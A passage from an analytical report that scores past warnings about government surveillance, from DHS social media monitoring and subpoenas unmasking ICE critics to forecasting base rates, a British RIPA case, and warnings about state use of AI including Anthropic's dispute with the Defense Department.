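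Young, a Reagan appointee, ruled on September 30, 2025, that Rubio and Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem had acted "intentionally to chill" speech and peaceful assembly (Good Morning America (2025)). In January 2026 he declared the policy unconstitutional and set it aside. He also gave members of the two associations a quick way to challenge changes to their immigration status, but the appeals court suspended that part, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *American Association of University Professors v. Rubio*.

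The appeal was fully briefed by late 2026 and awaits oral argument. The dispute is partly about whether immigration law bars courts from hearing such a case, and AAUP (2026) argued in its brief that the law does not. A reversal on that ground would not show that Young got the facts wrong.

A second judge, Noël Wise, reached a similar conclusion in August 2026, when she ruled for Stanford University's student newspaper in a separate case. Wise wrote that freedom of speech "is not the government's to take" (Spitalniak (2026), in *Judge rules Trump policies deporting foreign students based on speech unconstitutional*). The government has appealed that ruling too, and the appeals court agreed to hear the case quickly, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Fast-Tracks Trump Admin's Student Speech Appeal*.

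### Demands to identify anonymous critics

DHS can issue an administrative subpoena without a judge's approval. Two of the laws it relies on concern immigration inquiries and customs records, as Thompson (2026) noted in a letter to technology companies. A company can refuse to comply, and DHS must then go to court to enforce the subpoena. In 2017 border officials used the customs law to demand the name behind a Twitter account that criticized the immigration service. They dropped the demand a day after Twitter sued.

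Demands for the identities of online critics, an embarrassment in 2017, became routine in 2025. Frenkel and Isaac (2026) reported that Google, Reddit, Discord and Meta had received hundreds of subpoenas for the identities behind accounts that criticized ICE or posted its agents' locations. Google, Meta and Reddit complied with some of them.

Court records show how one demand unfolded:

1. On September 11, 2025, DHS asked Meta who ran Montco Community Watch, a group of accounts that reported ICE sightings in Montgomery County, Pennsylvania, to about 10,000 followers.
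2. On October 3 Meta told the owner that it would hand over the information unless he or she went to court within ten days.
3. The ACLU asked a court to block the subpoena on October 16.
4. At a hearing on January 14, 2026, the government argued that DHS could investigate threats to its officers or obstruction of their work.
5. Two days later DHS withdrew the subpoena, so the judge never ruled on it.

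Another subpoena is harder to explain as a way to protect officers. A man emailed a DHS lawyer, urging "common sense and decency" in an asylum seeker's case. Four hours later, DHS sent Google a subpoena for information about him, according to the ACLU of Pennsylvania, which represented him. Two federal agents and a police officer later questioned him at home about the email. DHS withdrew this subpoena too after he challenged it. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS uses administrative subpoenas to obtain personal data from critics* (2026) reports that his lawyers said they knew of five such cases.

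The withdrawals may mean that DHS expected to lose, or that it did not think identifying someone was worth a lawsuit. The publicly known cases mostly involve people who were notified and found a lawyer. According to EFF, a Cornell doctoral student had no chance to object in April 2025 because Google complied before telling him. Former officials and experts estimate that DHS issues thousands or tens of thousands of administrative subpoenas a year for all purposes. Nobody has published how many concern speech, so the rate of misuse is unknown.

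In 2026 prosecutors began using grand jury subpoenas. In at least two cases they did so after officials had abandoned an administrative demand, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Wants to Know Who on Reddit, X Criticizes ICE's Tactics*. Prosecutors usually issue these subpoenas without a judge's involvement, and courts presume they are reasonable. Anyone who objects must show there is "no reasonable possibility" that the material is relevant to an investigation, as Just Security explained. In their subpoenas, prosecutors told X and Reddit to send the records to an ICE office, The Washington Times reported.

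Four anonymous users filed a class action on November 16. They allege that prosecutors have issued at least 35 such subpoenas in an inquiry called "Investigation 18", and that the inquiry is retaliatory (ACLU's *Lawsuit Alleges Sprawling Federal Grand Jury Investigation into Anonymous ICE Critics Online* (2026)). The government's written reply is due on December 14. Judge James Boasberg, who ruled against the FBI's searches in 2018 while on the FISA court, will hear arguments on January 6, 2027.

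### New software

ICE has also been buying more powerful monitoring tools. In September 2025 it agreed to pay $5.7 million for software from Zignal Labs, which uses AI to analyze billions of posts a day. The next month Wired reported that ICE planned to hire nearly 30 contractors to search social media for leads around the clock.

Epstein (2026) alleged in *AI-Powered Surveillance Is Turning the United States into a Digital Police State* that two other suppliers, Palantir and Babel Street, use machine learning to flag criticism of the administration as suspicious. Epstein works for the ACLU of Massachusetts and cited news reports and other campaigners rather than contracts. A contract would prove that an agency bought a tool, but showing whom the agency used it on requires logs or testimony.

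In 2019 the Brennan Center cited studies in which the best software misread at least a fifth of posts. Its point about accuracy is now dated because language models handle slang and context far better, which should reduce mistakes like the "destroy America" case. The same improvement also makes it easier to find people who actually hold a disfavored opinion.

### The government's case

One of officials' three main arguments is that posts are public, so reading them invades nobody's privacy. This is a good answer to the claim that police need a warrant to look at Twitter. It doesn't apply to finding out who runs an anonymous account, since that is private, or to punishing someone for what they wrote.

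They also argue that foreigners have no right to a visa. Rubio relies on a 1952 immigration law that allows deportation when someone's presence could have "potentially serious adverse foreign policy consequences", according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge finds Trump officials unlawfully targeted noncitizens for deportation over Gaza protests*. The law gives him wide discretion, and higher courts have yet to decide whether he may use it against lawful speech. In court, however, the government denied having any policy of targeting pro-Palestinian advocates, and a Justice Department lawyer called the policy "a product of the imagination". The denial was hard to reconcile with Hatch's testimony and Rubio's public statements.

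The third argument, that threats are real, is the strongest. In September 2025 a gunman fired on an ICE office in Dallas and killed two detainees. Officials said he had looked up apps that track agents. DHS says assaults and death threats against its officers have risen sharply (The Indiana Lawyer). One of the four plaintiffs in the November lawsuit had posted "Burn ICE to the ground", according to ABC News' *ACLU seeks court order blocking Trump administration's efforts to unmask ICE critics* (2026). The post reads more like rhetoric than a plan, but an investigator could reasonably examine it further. In *Feds trying to unmask ICE critics with grand jury* (Robinson, 2026), an ICE spokesperson said that any claim of suppressing free speech is "categorically FALSE" and that the agency investigates credible threats. That explanation is plausible for some posts, but not for a polite email to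 a government lawyer.

### Months instead of decades

| Episode | Started | Documented | Delay | How the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DHS media monitoring contract | By early 2010 | January 2012 | About 2 years | EPIC's lawsuit |
| Police use of Geofeedia at protests | 2014 | October 2016 | About 2 years | Records requests |
| Border officials' list | By January 2019 | March 2019 | At least 2 months | Leak |
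| Reports on journalists | July 2020 | July 2020 | Days | Leak |
| Reports on foreign students | March 2025 | July 2025 | 4 months | Testimony |
| Montco subpoena | September 2025 | October 2025 | 5 weeks | Meta told the user |

The median delay is about three months, compared with 15 years for the programs that the Church Committee examined. The delay is shorter partly because the government wanted people to know. A policy meant to discourage speech works only if the speakers hear about it, and Rubio announced the revocations himself. Arrests are also hard to hide, and technology companies often notify their users, which the telegraph companies in SHAMROCK never did.

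However, the comparison makes the present look better than it is, because the table can't include misuse that is still secret, such as any that began in 2025 and won't surface until 2040. The move to grand juries, which work in secret, could also lengthen the delays before disclosure.

### Verdicts

The table scores EPIC's 2012 statement and the predictions in the Brennan Center's 2019 report, combining their claims about self-censorship. Two of the "confirmed" verdicts, on discrimination and on sharing, are based largely on the AAUP trial and would need to be reconsidered if a higher court rejected Young's findings of fact.

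| Date | Speaker | Claim | Official assurance | Outcome | Documented | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | EPIC | DHS monitoring will record lawful dissent | The program respects the First Amendment | Information on more than 600 protests; reports on student activists | 2019–25 | Confirmed |
| 2012 | EPIC | DHS could build files on bloggers and activists | Same | The border list and the Portland reports | 2019–20 | Confirmed |
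| 2012 | EPIC | DHS will share the records with state and foreign partners | The program complies with the Privacy Act | Portland reports sent to police; Mexico asked to bar 14 Americans | 2020–21 | Confirmed |
| 2012 | EPIC | Unverified posts will spread errors | Same | Analysts wrongly linked Öztürk to a group, but the source was not clearly social media | 2025 | Partly confirmed |
| 2012, 2019 | EPIC and Brennan Center | People will censor themselves | None | Some academics withdrew from public debate, but arrests frightened them as well as monitoring | 2025 | Partly confirmed |
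| 2019 | Brennan Center | Vague standards will allow discrimination over political or religious views | Social media will not be the only reason for refusing entry | A court found that officials punished pro-Palestinian views | 2025 | Confirmed |
| 2019 | Brennan Center | A friend's post could keep a traveler out | Same | Ajjawi's account, which officials did not confirm | 2019 | Partly confirmed |
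| 2019 | Brennan Center | Sharing will make improper targeting more likely | None | DHS reports supported the State Department's action against students | 2025 | Confirmed |
| 2019 | Brennan Center | Continuous monitoring of foreigners will expand | None | Continuous vetting of 55 million visa holders | 2025 | Confirmed |
| 2019 | Brennan Center | Screening accounts will seldom identify threats | None | Officials saw little value, but no full evaluation is public | 2023 | Partly confirmed |
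| 2019 | Brennan Center | Automated tools will misread many posts | None | No public error rates for the tools now in use | None | Not yet testable |
| 2019 | Brennan Center | DHS may continuously monitor young Muslim men as a group | None | No such program known | None | Not confirmed |
| 2012 | DHS | Assurance: its media monitoring is lawful | n/a | No court decided the question | None | Not yet testable |
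| 2025 | Justice Department | Assurance: no policy targets pro-Palestinian advocates | n/a | A court found that one did; appeal pending | 2025 | Not confirmed |
| 2026 | ICE | Assurance: it investigates threats and does not suppress speech | n/a | Subpoenas withdrawn before any ruling; class action pending | None | Not yet testable |

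## How often the warnings were right, and what forecasters can learn

The eight tables of verdicts contain 74 warnings, made between 1928 and 2024. A reform or cancellation averted four of the dangers, and five warnings cannot be tested yet. Of the other 65 warnings, 28 came true in full, 21 in part and 16 not at all. The critics were therefore fully right 43 percent of the time and at least partly right 75 percent of the time.

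### Totals by kind of claim

| Kind of claim | Confirmed | Partly confirmed | Not confirmed | Averted | Not yet testable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A capability will exist | 5 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 15 |
| Officials will break the rules | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 12 |
| The power will spread to other purposes | 8 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 15 |
| Officials will turn it on political opponents | 4 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
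| It will help end free government | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Other | 5 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 15 |
| All | 28 | 21 | 16 | 4 | 5 | 74 |

The capability row includes claims about how much a tool would collect, and the row on political opponents includes four claims about race, ethnicity or religion. "Other" covers claims about errors, hackers, secrecy, self-censorship and public reaction. Some claims could fit more than one row, so a difference of one or two between rows means little.

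Critics were most accurate when they predicted function creep. Of the 13 such warnings that have had a fair test, eight came true in full and three in part. Warnings of rule-breaking were almost as accurate. Critics were less reliable about capabilities, partly because they overestimated scale. In three of the six failed warnings about capabilities, critics predicted monitoring on an enormous scale. One example is the telephone companies' fear for everyone's private life.

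All four warnings of political targeting that came true in full were about social media monitoring. Of those about other tools, six came true in part and two failed. But these counts leave out the worst political targeting on record, the FBI's campaign against Martin Luther King Jr. and similar programs. The scoring excluded the best-known early warnings to avoid favoring the critics, so the earliest political targeting warning counted dates from 2003.

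### Official assurances

The tables also contain 26 official assurances. Of the 21 that have had a fair test, 15 (71 percent) failed, four held up in part and two held up completely. The other five are not yet testable. Officials also made four claims about safety, such as that surveillance had helped to prevent 54 terrorist plots. None has been fully borne out so far.

These figures exaggerate how often officials are wrong. The warnings came from founding documents, and every checkable claim in them was counted, but the officials' assurances weren't chosen systematically. Most are in the tables because they answered a warning or later became notorious, so many routine statements that turned out to be accurate are missing.

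The comparison is also lopsided because a single case can both confirm a warning that officials will misuse a power and refute an assurance that they never will. For example, the FBI's improper searches of foreign-intelligence data confirmed one of Feingold's predictions and refuted two assurances. Counting the failed assurances therefore largely means counting the same evidence twice.

### How much the scoring rules matter

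| Scoring rule | Warnings counted | Confirmed | At least partly confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All warnings with a fair test | 65 | 43% | 75% |
| Averted warnings count as wrong | 69 | 41% | 71% |
| Averted warnings count as right | 69 | 46% | 77% |
| Warnings from insiders left out | 56 | 38% | 71% |
| Only claims that name a power and a use | 23 | 26% | 70% |
| Only the less specific claims | 42 | 52% | 79% |

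Treating "partly confirmed" as a miss lowers the total far more than any decision about averted warnings.

The insiders, Church and the senators who had read classified files, made nine of the tested claims and got none wrong. They were mostly hinting at things they already knew. That explains their success better than the traits Luu found in the more accurate forecasters, which were deep knowledge of their subject and learning from their mistakes.

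Specific claims, which can be wrong in more ways, came fully true half as often as the others. A specific claim identifies a power and either the people officials would use it on or the purpose they would use it for. Feingold's forecast that officials would use secret searches in ordinary criminal cases meets this definition. His statement that Section 215 "has been misused" doesn't, because it identifies neither a target nor a purpose.

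All these percentages are less precise than they look. The ACLU and Feingold made 35 of the 74 claims, and several verdicts depend on the same events. If a higher court rejected the findings of fact in the trial over deporting pro-Palestinian academics, for example, the strict total could fall to 40 percent.

### Earlier attempts to keep score

Most earlier efforts to score predictions covered only one person's. In a newspaper column, Herbert Markley reported a study that found that over 100 of 137 predictions in George Orwell's novel *1984* had come true by 1978. The study was probably Goodman's *Countdown to 1984* (1978), an article in The Futurist magazine. Markley used the score to complain about energy taxes, inflation and falling productivity.

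The New American's *The 60th Anniversary of Orwell's 1984* (2009) gives very loose matches for examples from a list of 137 "predictions". It pairs the creation of the Department of Homeland Security with leaders in the novel taking dictatorial powers after an atomic attack, and large televisions that show violence with the giant screens that teach Orwell's characters to hate. The article also quotes a preface to the novel in which the broadcaster Walter Cronkite wrote that people who grade Orwell's predictions "miss the point", since the book is a warning about power.

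The Orwell score is about 73 percent, almost the same as the 75 percent for surveillance warnings when partial successes count. The similarity is a coincidence, but it shows that loose matching can produce a respectable score.

Techdirt's *The Wyden Siren* calls Senator Wyden's record of veiled warnings "essentially perfect". Wyden has had other real successes beyond the phone program, including his exposure of the government's collection of smartphone notification data from Apple and Google. But the article gives no outcome for his 2015 warning about a secret Justice Department opinion. A public letter from early 2026 prompted the article. In it, Wyden told the CIA's director only that he had "deep concerns about CIA activities". That warning is so vague that almost any later CIA scandal would seem to confirm it and no outcome could disprove it.

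### Warnings that cannot fail

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, has studied this problem among political experts. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock (2015) said that well-known pundits seem to make risky predictions without actually doing so. They describe a vivid outcome but leave out the conditions, the time frame and the likelihood, so nobody can check whether they were right.

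People interpret words such as "possible" and "likely" differently. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba in 1961. Military chiefs put the chance of success at roughly 30 percent but told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance", which he reportedly took to mean better odds. *vague verbiage in forecasting*, an online post, describes a workshop where people's readings of "fair chance" ranged from 15 to 75 percent.

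Many surveillance warnings say that officials "could" or "may" misuse a power. Taken literally, such a warning can't be proved wrong, because a power that nobody has misused could still be misused tomorrow. The verdicts therefore treat "could" as a prediction that the misuse will happen, which holds some speakers to a stronger claim than they intended.

Forecasting tournaments avoid the problem by asking for a probability and a deadline. Organizers then calculate a Brier score. In its simplest form, this is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 percent gets 0.25.

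Suppose a critic had given all 65 tested warnings a 100 percent chance of coming true and an official had given them all zero.

| Forecaster | Average score if only full confirmations count | Average score if partial ones count too |
|---|---|---|
| Critic who always says 100 percent | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Official who always says 0 percent | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| Someone who always says 50 percent | 0.25 | 0.25 |
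| Someone who always says 75 percent | 0.35 | 0.19 |

Even on the count that favors critics, complete certainty does no better than saying 50 percent every time.

A campaigner could make a warning checkable by saying, for example, that there is a 40 percent chance that within three years an audit will find at least 100 searches for people who attended a protest. This is less stirring than warning of "a total surveillance society", but both sides could learn from the result.

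Tetlock's research provides less guidance about distant events. The questions in the tournaments his team won from 2011 to 2015 generally concerned events less than a year away, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. Collins notes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that simple algorithms did better than the experts in Tetlock's earlier study, which ran for almost 20 years. Mullins, in *Retrospective Analysis Longterm Forecasts Final Report*, cites earlier work showing that technology forecasts more than ten years ahead were less accurate than shorter-range ones. Surveillance warnings usually have no deadline, so their hit rate isn't comparable with tournament results.

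### Forgotten warnings and successful reforms

Scoring whole documents only partly corrects for people's habit of forgetting the warnings that failed.

People forget reassuring forecasts too. According to one preserved by Elon University, Orwell's vision had "evaporated" with the fall of the Nazi and communist regimes, and ordinary citizens would use their own devices to keep Big Brother under surveillance. This was partly right, since bystanders now often film the police, but hardly anyone quotes it in arguments about surveillance. A fairer sample would include every prediction by witnesses on both sides at a set of congressional hearings, with the hearings chosen before anyone checked how the predictions turned out.

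Successful reforms, by contrast, make past warnings look less accurate, because "averted" covers only dangers that a reform or cancellation stopped completely. For example, the 1968 wiretapping law may have helped to keep wiretaps rare, but the telephone companies' warning about everyone's private life still counts as "not confirmed". Nobody can say how many misses would have been hits without such laws.

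### How long misuse stayed hidden

The 22 detection delays in these cases range from a few days, for the reports on journalists in Portland, to 64 years, for the Census Bureau's list of Japanese Americans. The median is about four years.

| When the misuse started | Episodes | Median delay | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1970 | 8 | 18 years | 7 to 64 years |
| 2001 to 2009 | 4 | About 6 years | 4 to 12 years |
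| 2010 or later | 10 | About 3 months | Days to 3 years |

Some of the improvement is real, but the table can't include misuse that is still secret. A researcher who tried the same exercise in 1970 would have missed all seven programs in the Church Committee's table.

### What silence is worth

Officials often point out that nobody has documented any abuse of a power. The value of that evidence depends on how likely oversight is to find abuse if it exists.

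Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 70 percent chance that officials are abusing a power. If they are, oversight has a 10 percent chance of exposing the abuse each year. Four years then pass without a scandal.

1. The chance that officials abuse the power and nobody finds out for four years is 0.7 × 0.9⁴ = 0.459.
2. The chance that there is no abuse, and therefore no scandal, is 0.3.
3. The chance of abuse, given the silence, is 0.459 / (0.459 + 0.3) = 0.605, or about 60 percent.

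Four years without exposed abuse have lowered the estimate by only ten points. If independent auditors instead check the logs and have a 60 percent chance of exposing abuse each year, the first figure becomes 0.7 × 0.4⁴ = 0.018, and the estimate falls to 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.3), or about 6 percent. With weak oversight, it would take 29 years without exposed abuse to bring the estimate below 10 percent.

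A forecaster who doesn't know which kind of oversight applies, and gives each even odds, should end up at about 44 percent.

The detection delays suggest roughly which annual chance of detection is realistic. If abuse had a steady 10 percent chance of being detected each year, the median delay would be between six and seven years. The median delay for misuse that began before 1970 was 18 years, which implies a chance of just under 4 percent a year. At that rate, four years without a detection would lower the estimate only from 70 to 67 percent. Even 4 percent may be too high, because the delays exclude abuse that nobody ever found.

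The calculation assumes that the chance of exposure stays the same, but officials can change it by deciding what to record. Techdirt's *The Wyden Siren Goes Off Again* quotes a March 2026 speech in which Wyden complained that the FBI had refused to keep a simple spreadsheet of the sensitive searches its deputy director considered. The inspector general had asked for one. If an agency keeps no usable records and nobody leaks, the chance of exposure is close to zero, so the absence of revelations is almost no evidence that a warning was wrong.

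### Why the misuse rates can't be combined

Only a few reviews allow anyone to estimate a misuse rate, the share of uses that were improper.

| What reviewers checked | Share improper | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 293 national security letters | 7.5% | Possible violations, and the files were not a random sample |
| FBI queries, April 2020 to March 2021 | 18% | The FBI audited itself |
| FBI queries after the 2021 changes | 4% | Same |
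| FBI queries, April to November 2024 | 1.5% | Leaves out searches through the filtering tool |
| 610 draft reports from fusion centers | About 7% | Possible violations that reviewers caught before publication |
| Nearly 18,000 numbers on the NSA's alert list | Nearly 90% | An automated system, and most matches probably led nowhere |

An average of these rates would be meaningless. A letter can demand records on thousands of telephone numbers, while a query might return nothing. Some reviewers counted possible violations and others counted established ones. An agency with strict rules can also have a higher rate than one with permissive rules.

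Pooling the raw numbers is even worse. The alert list has about 60 times as many entries as the set of national security letters, so it dominates the combined rate of about 88 percent, making that rate useless for judging the letters.

None of these rates measures political targeting. The FBI's recorded rate fell sharply after the 2021 changes, so forecasters should be wary of applying an old misuse rate to a system redesigned since.

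### A British comparison

Nearly all the evidence so far is American. Britain's Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 (RIPA) is a modest test of whether the pattern holds elsewhere.

The Independent reported that the act was originally written for nine organizations, including the police and the security services, but had come to cover 792 public authorities, 474 of them local councils. In one year, 46 councils used it 1,343 times to investigate suspected offenses ranging from benefit fraud to dog fouling and misuse of disabled parking badges.

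The best-known case began in February 2008, when Poole Borough Council suspected Jenny Paton of lying about her address to get her child into a popular school. Officials secretly watched the family for about three weeks and examined their rubbish, according to Panopticon's *LANDMARK IPT DECISION ON LOCAL AUTHORITY'S USE OF RIPA*. Paton found out only when officials told her during a meeting about the school application.

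In 2010 the tribunal that hears surveillance complaints ruled that checking a school application was not a proper purpose under the act. The council apologized and said it would stop using the act for school places, as Local Government Lawyer's *Local authority loses school catchment surveillance case* reported. UK Human Rights Blog's *Spying on school parents was unlawful and breach of human rights* (2010) cautioned that the ruling might not stop other councils from spying on families for similar reasons.

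Councils argued that they needed the powers against serious offenders such as rogue traders and illegal waste dumpers, according to The Independent. The government still promised to limit the powers to serious crime and require a magistrate's approval, and the approval rule took effect in 2012.

By 2017 councils were authorizing covert surveillance of this kind about 310 times a year, according to IPCO, the office that oversees British surveillance powers. That is less than a quarter of the number 46 councils had reported earlier, although the earlier figure may include other uses of the act. The new rule probably explains only part of the decline, because law enforcement agencies, which didn't need a magistrate's approval, had also cut their use from about 20,000 authorizations a year to about 6,000 over roughly a decade.

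Surveillance as a whole did not shrink. IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner's 2023 Annual Report* (2025) reported just under 360,000 authorizations across all powers in 2023, with applications rising by 9 to 10 percent a year.

The British case fits the American record on function creep and rule-breaking, but it is weak confirmation, since Poole is well known because the council lost. It also shows only that the same problems occur in Britain, not that British critics predicted them. Britain has independent courts and a free press, so the case is a poor guide to countries without them, where misuse may be more common but is probably proven less often.

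### Choosing a reference class

Reference-class forecasting predicts an outcome from what happened in similar past cases. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described its foundations in 1979. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) explains that forecasters tend to concentrate on the details of their own case and neglect how similar cases turned out. They can correct for this by moving their first guess toward the average for the class and widening their range of uncertainty.

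The hard part is deciding which cases are similar. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) recommends a class of cases broad enough for meaningful statistics but narrow enough to be comparable. The surveillance record rarely offers both. If campaigners warn that police will use a new camera network against protesters, for example, at least three classes would be reasonable.

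| Reference class | Warnings with a fair test | Confirmed | At least partly confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All surveillance warnings | 65 | 43% | 75% |
| Warnings of political targeting | 14 | 29% | 79% |
| Warnings of political targeting, without social media | 8 | 0% | 75% |

Mellers and colleagues trained forecasters to consider several reference classes before turning to the details of a case. Here the classes give similar estimates for at least partial confirmation, roughly a three in four chance. Their estimates for full confirmation vary, and 20 or 30 percent seems a sensible starting point. The forecaster can then adjust for the size of the network, the rules for searching it and whether anyone audits the logs.

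These base rates apply only to warnings that experienced critics thought worth publishing. They don't measure how many protesters the police would watch.

### Two readings of the record

Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Cindy Cohn, a digital-rights lawyer, argue in *25 Years of Mass Surveillance Is Enough* (2026) that the surveillance built after September 11 has grown far beyond its original justification and is now a routine tool of law enforcement. Much of the data comes from private companies, and the FBI's director recently confirmed that the bureau buys information about Americans from data brokers. Schneier and Cohn also point out that officials have never published a full comparison of the programs' costs and benefits.

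The essay claims, in effect, that the warnings of function creep came true, and the totals support this. Its two authors are longtime critics of mass surveillance, but their evidence for this claim comes largely from official records. Their examples don't show how often police misuse the tools, and the lack of a full official analysis doesn't prove that the tools are useless.

In AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, Jeffrey Heninger used history to challenge the view that a long ban on advanced AI would require a worldwide police state. He imagined telling someone in 1978 that the United States would build no new nuclear power plants until 2023. That person might have expected a nuclear war, an economic collapse or "an Orwellian police state in time for 1984". Instead, regulation made new plants uneconomical while the rest of society carried on.

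Heninger was writing about bans on technology, so his examples are only indirect evidence about surveillance. Unlike surveillance, a ban on building reactors doesn't give officials information about their opponents. Still, his argument fits the warnings that free government would end. Two of those warnings had a fair test, and neither came true.

The two readings can both be true, because a surveillance power can spread widely in a country that remains free. But the evidence for Schneier and Cohn's reading is much stronger, because it includes 13 tested warnings about function creep. The other reading relies on only two failed predictions of disaster. Even if half of all such warnings were correct, two independent ones would both fail a quarter of the time.

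History is also a poor guide to unprecedented events. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* acknowledges that forecasts based on past cases can miss extreme outcomes. For most of the time since Olmstead's case, the cost of surveillance has limited how many people the government could watch. If that cost falls far enough, the past failure rate for predictions of tyranny may no longer apply.

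## Judging present warnings about AI misuse by states

Until recently, someone had to listen to each tapped call and read each opened letter. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can now do much of that work. Five recent warnings about what governments might do with AI are clear enough to compare with the historical record:

- Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, wrote that AI can combine the records agencies buy into "a comprehensive picture of any person's life". He heads Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.
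- Patel (2026), in *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, argued that using language models for foreign-intelligence surveillance erodes the rules that protect Americans.
- Ball (2026), in *We’re sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, imagined the FBI running hundreds of AI personas that join protesters' private chat groups and gather their plans.
- Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* describes intelligence agencies in Britain, and probably most other countries, as using AI "with few guardrails or consequences".
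- Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warned in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a small group could use AI to seize power, even in an established democracy.

The table matches each warning with the results for past warnings of the same kind.

| Warning | Kind of claim | Past warnings tested | Fully true | At least partly true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, February 2026 | A capability will exist | 14 | 36% | 57% |
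| Privacy International, November 2026 | A capability will exist | 14 | 36% | 57% |
| Patel, July 2026 | Officials will break the rules | 10 | 60% | 80% |
| Ball, August 2026 | Officials will turn it on political opponents | 14 | 29% | 79% |
| Davidson and colleagues, April 2025 | It will help end free government | 2 | 0% | 0% |

Patel's warning could also count as a claim about function creep, but this would hardly change the base rates that apply to it, which would be 62 and 85 percent.

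Privacy International's warning is the hardest to score. The group wrote that agencies "appear" to use AI in many ways and that AI can "likely" map relationships and predict movements. The group was honest to hedge about a secret subject, but the hedging means that almost no evidence could prove the warning wrong.

Ball called his scenario a "near-future hypothetical". Part of it extends an old practice, since the FBI has long relied on informants and an AI persona would be a cheaper one. But the scenario also includes facial recognition systems loaded with protesters' faces in advance and preparations for mass arrests, and each added detail makes the whole less likely. If five details each had an independent 70 percent chance of coming true, the chance of all five would be about 17 percent.

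### Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department

Companies that sell AI to governments could refuse to let them use it for surveillance. The best test of this so far is Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that in fall 2025 the Defense Department told Anthropic to remove its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped all but two, which barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company that its concerns were "understandable" but that other vendors had never raised them, and he gave it until February 27 to agree.

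On February 28, a day after that deadline passed, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. Two days later it added a clause on surveillance, according to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) published the wording and reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

| Party | Terms on surveillance | Main argument |
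|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No mass surveillance of Americans; lawful foreign intelligence is allowed | The law has not caught up with AI, since agencies can buy Americans' records without a warrant |
| Defense Department | Any lawful use | Elected leaders, not a company, should decide how the military operates |
| OpenAI | No intentional surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data; the NSA would need a separate agreement | The clause makes a shared commitment explicit |

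The America First Policy Institute, which filed a brief supporting the government, argued that a company embedded in military systems can't keep "a private veto over lawful operations". This is a serious argument, because voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company. The argument is weaker for domestic surveillance, where officials have sometimes decided what was lawful by interpreting the law in secret. For example, the government's lawyers once persuaded the FISA court that every American's phone records were "relevant" to terrorism investigations.

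When Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, a label that Congress created for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. In August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the majority found the designation reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

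The appeals court noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Lin emphasized that Anthropic cannot change or shut down a model once the department has it. Both statements can be true, because a model can refuse a task even if its maker has no access to the model.

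For forecasters, the most important fact in Lin's order may be that the surveillance limit existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't enforce it technically or see how the department used Claude. The department also found another supplier within a day. A vendor's refusal should therefore lower an estimate of misuse only slightly, unless several leading companies refuse together.

OpenAI's clause may also permit more than it seems to. Tech Policy Press's *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal with the Department of Defense* noted that the clause bans only "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance, and asked how this affects Americans whose information turns up in large datasets. Section 702 has a similar gap. The law forbids agencies to target Americans, but the FBI searched for them in the messages it had collected.

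EPIC's *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data* concluded from a New York Times report that the department planned to spy on Americans, but the dispute doesn't prove this. OpenAI said the department shared its commitment to preventing domestic surveillance, an assurance that can't yet be tested.

### Reasons to raise the estimates

A shortage of staff still limited political surveillance in 2025. ICE had to take analysts off other work to report on even a small fraction of the people named by the website Canary Mission.

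Language models could largely remove this limit. An analyst who spends 30 seconds on each message needs about 1,040 eight-hour days to read a million of them. At a tenth of a cent per message, a price invented for illustration, a model could process them all for $1,000.

Ball, who worked on The Guardian's coverage of the Snowden leaks, called the threat of mass surveillance "the dog that never barked". He said the NSA collected far more than it could analyze. That fits the phone-records program, which nobody has documented being used for political targeting. But if a lack of analysts protected people more than the rules did, the program's record offers little reassurance now that AI could do more of the analysis.

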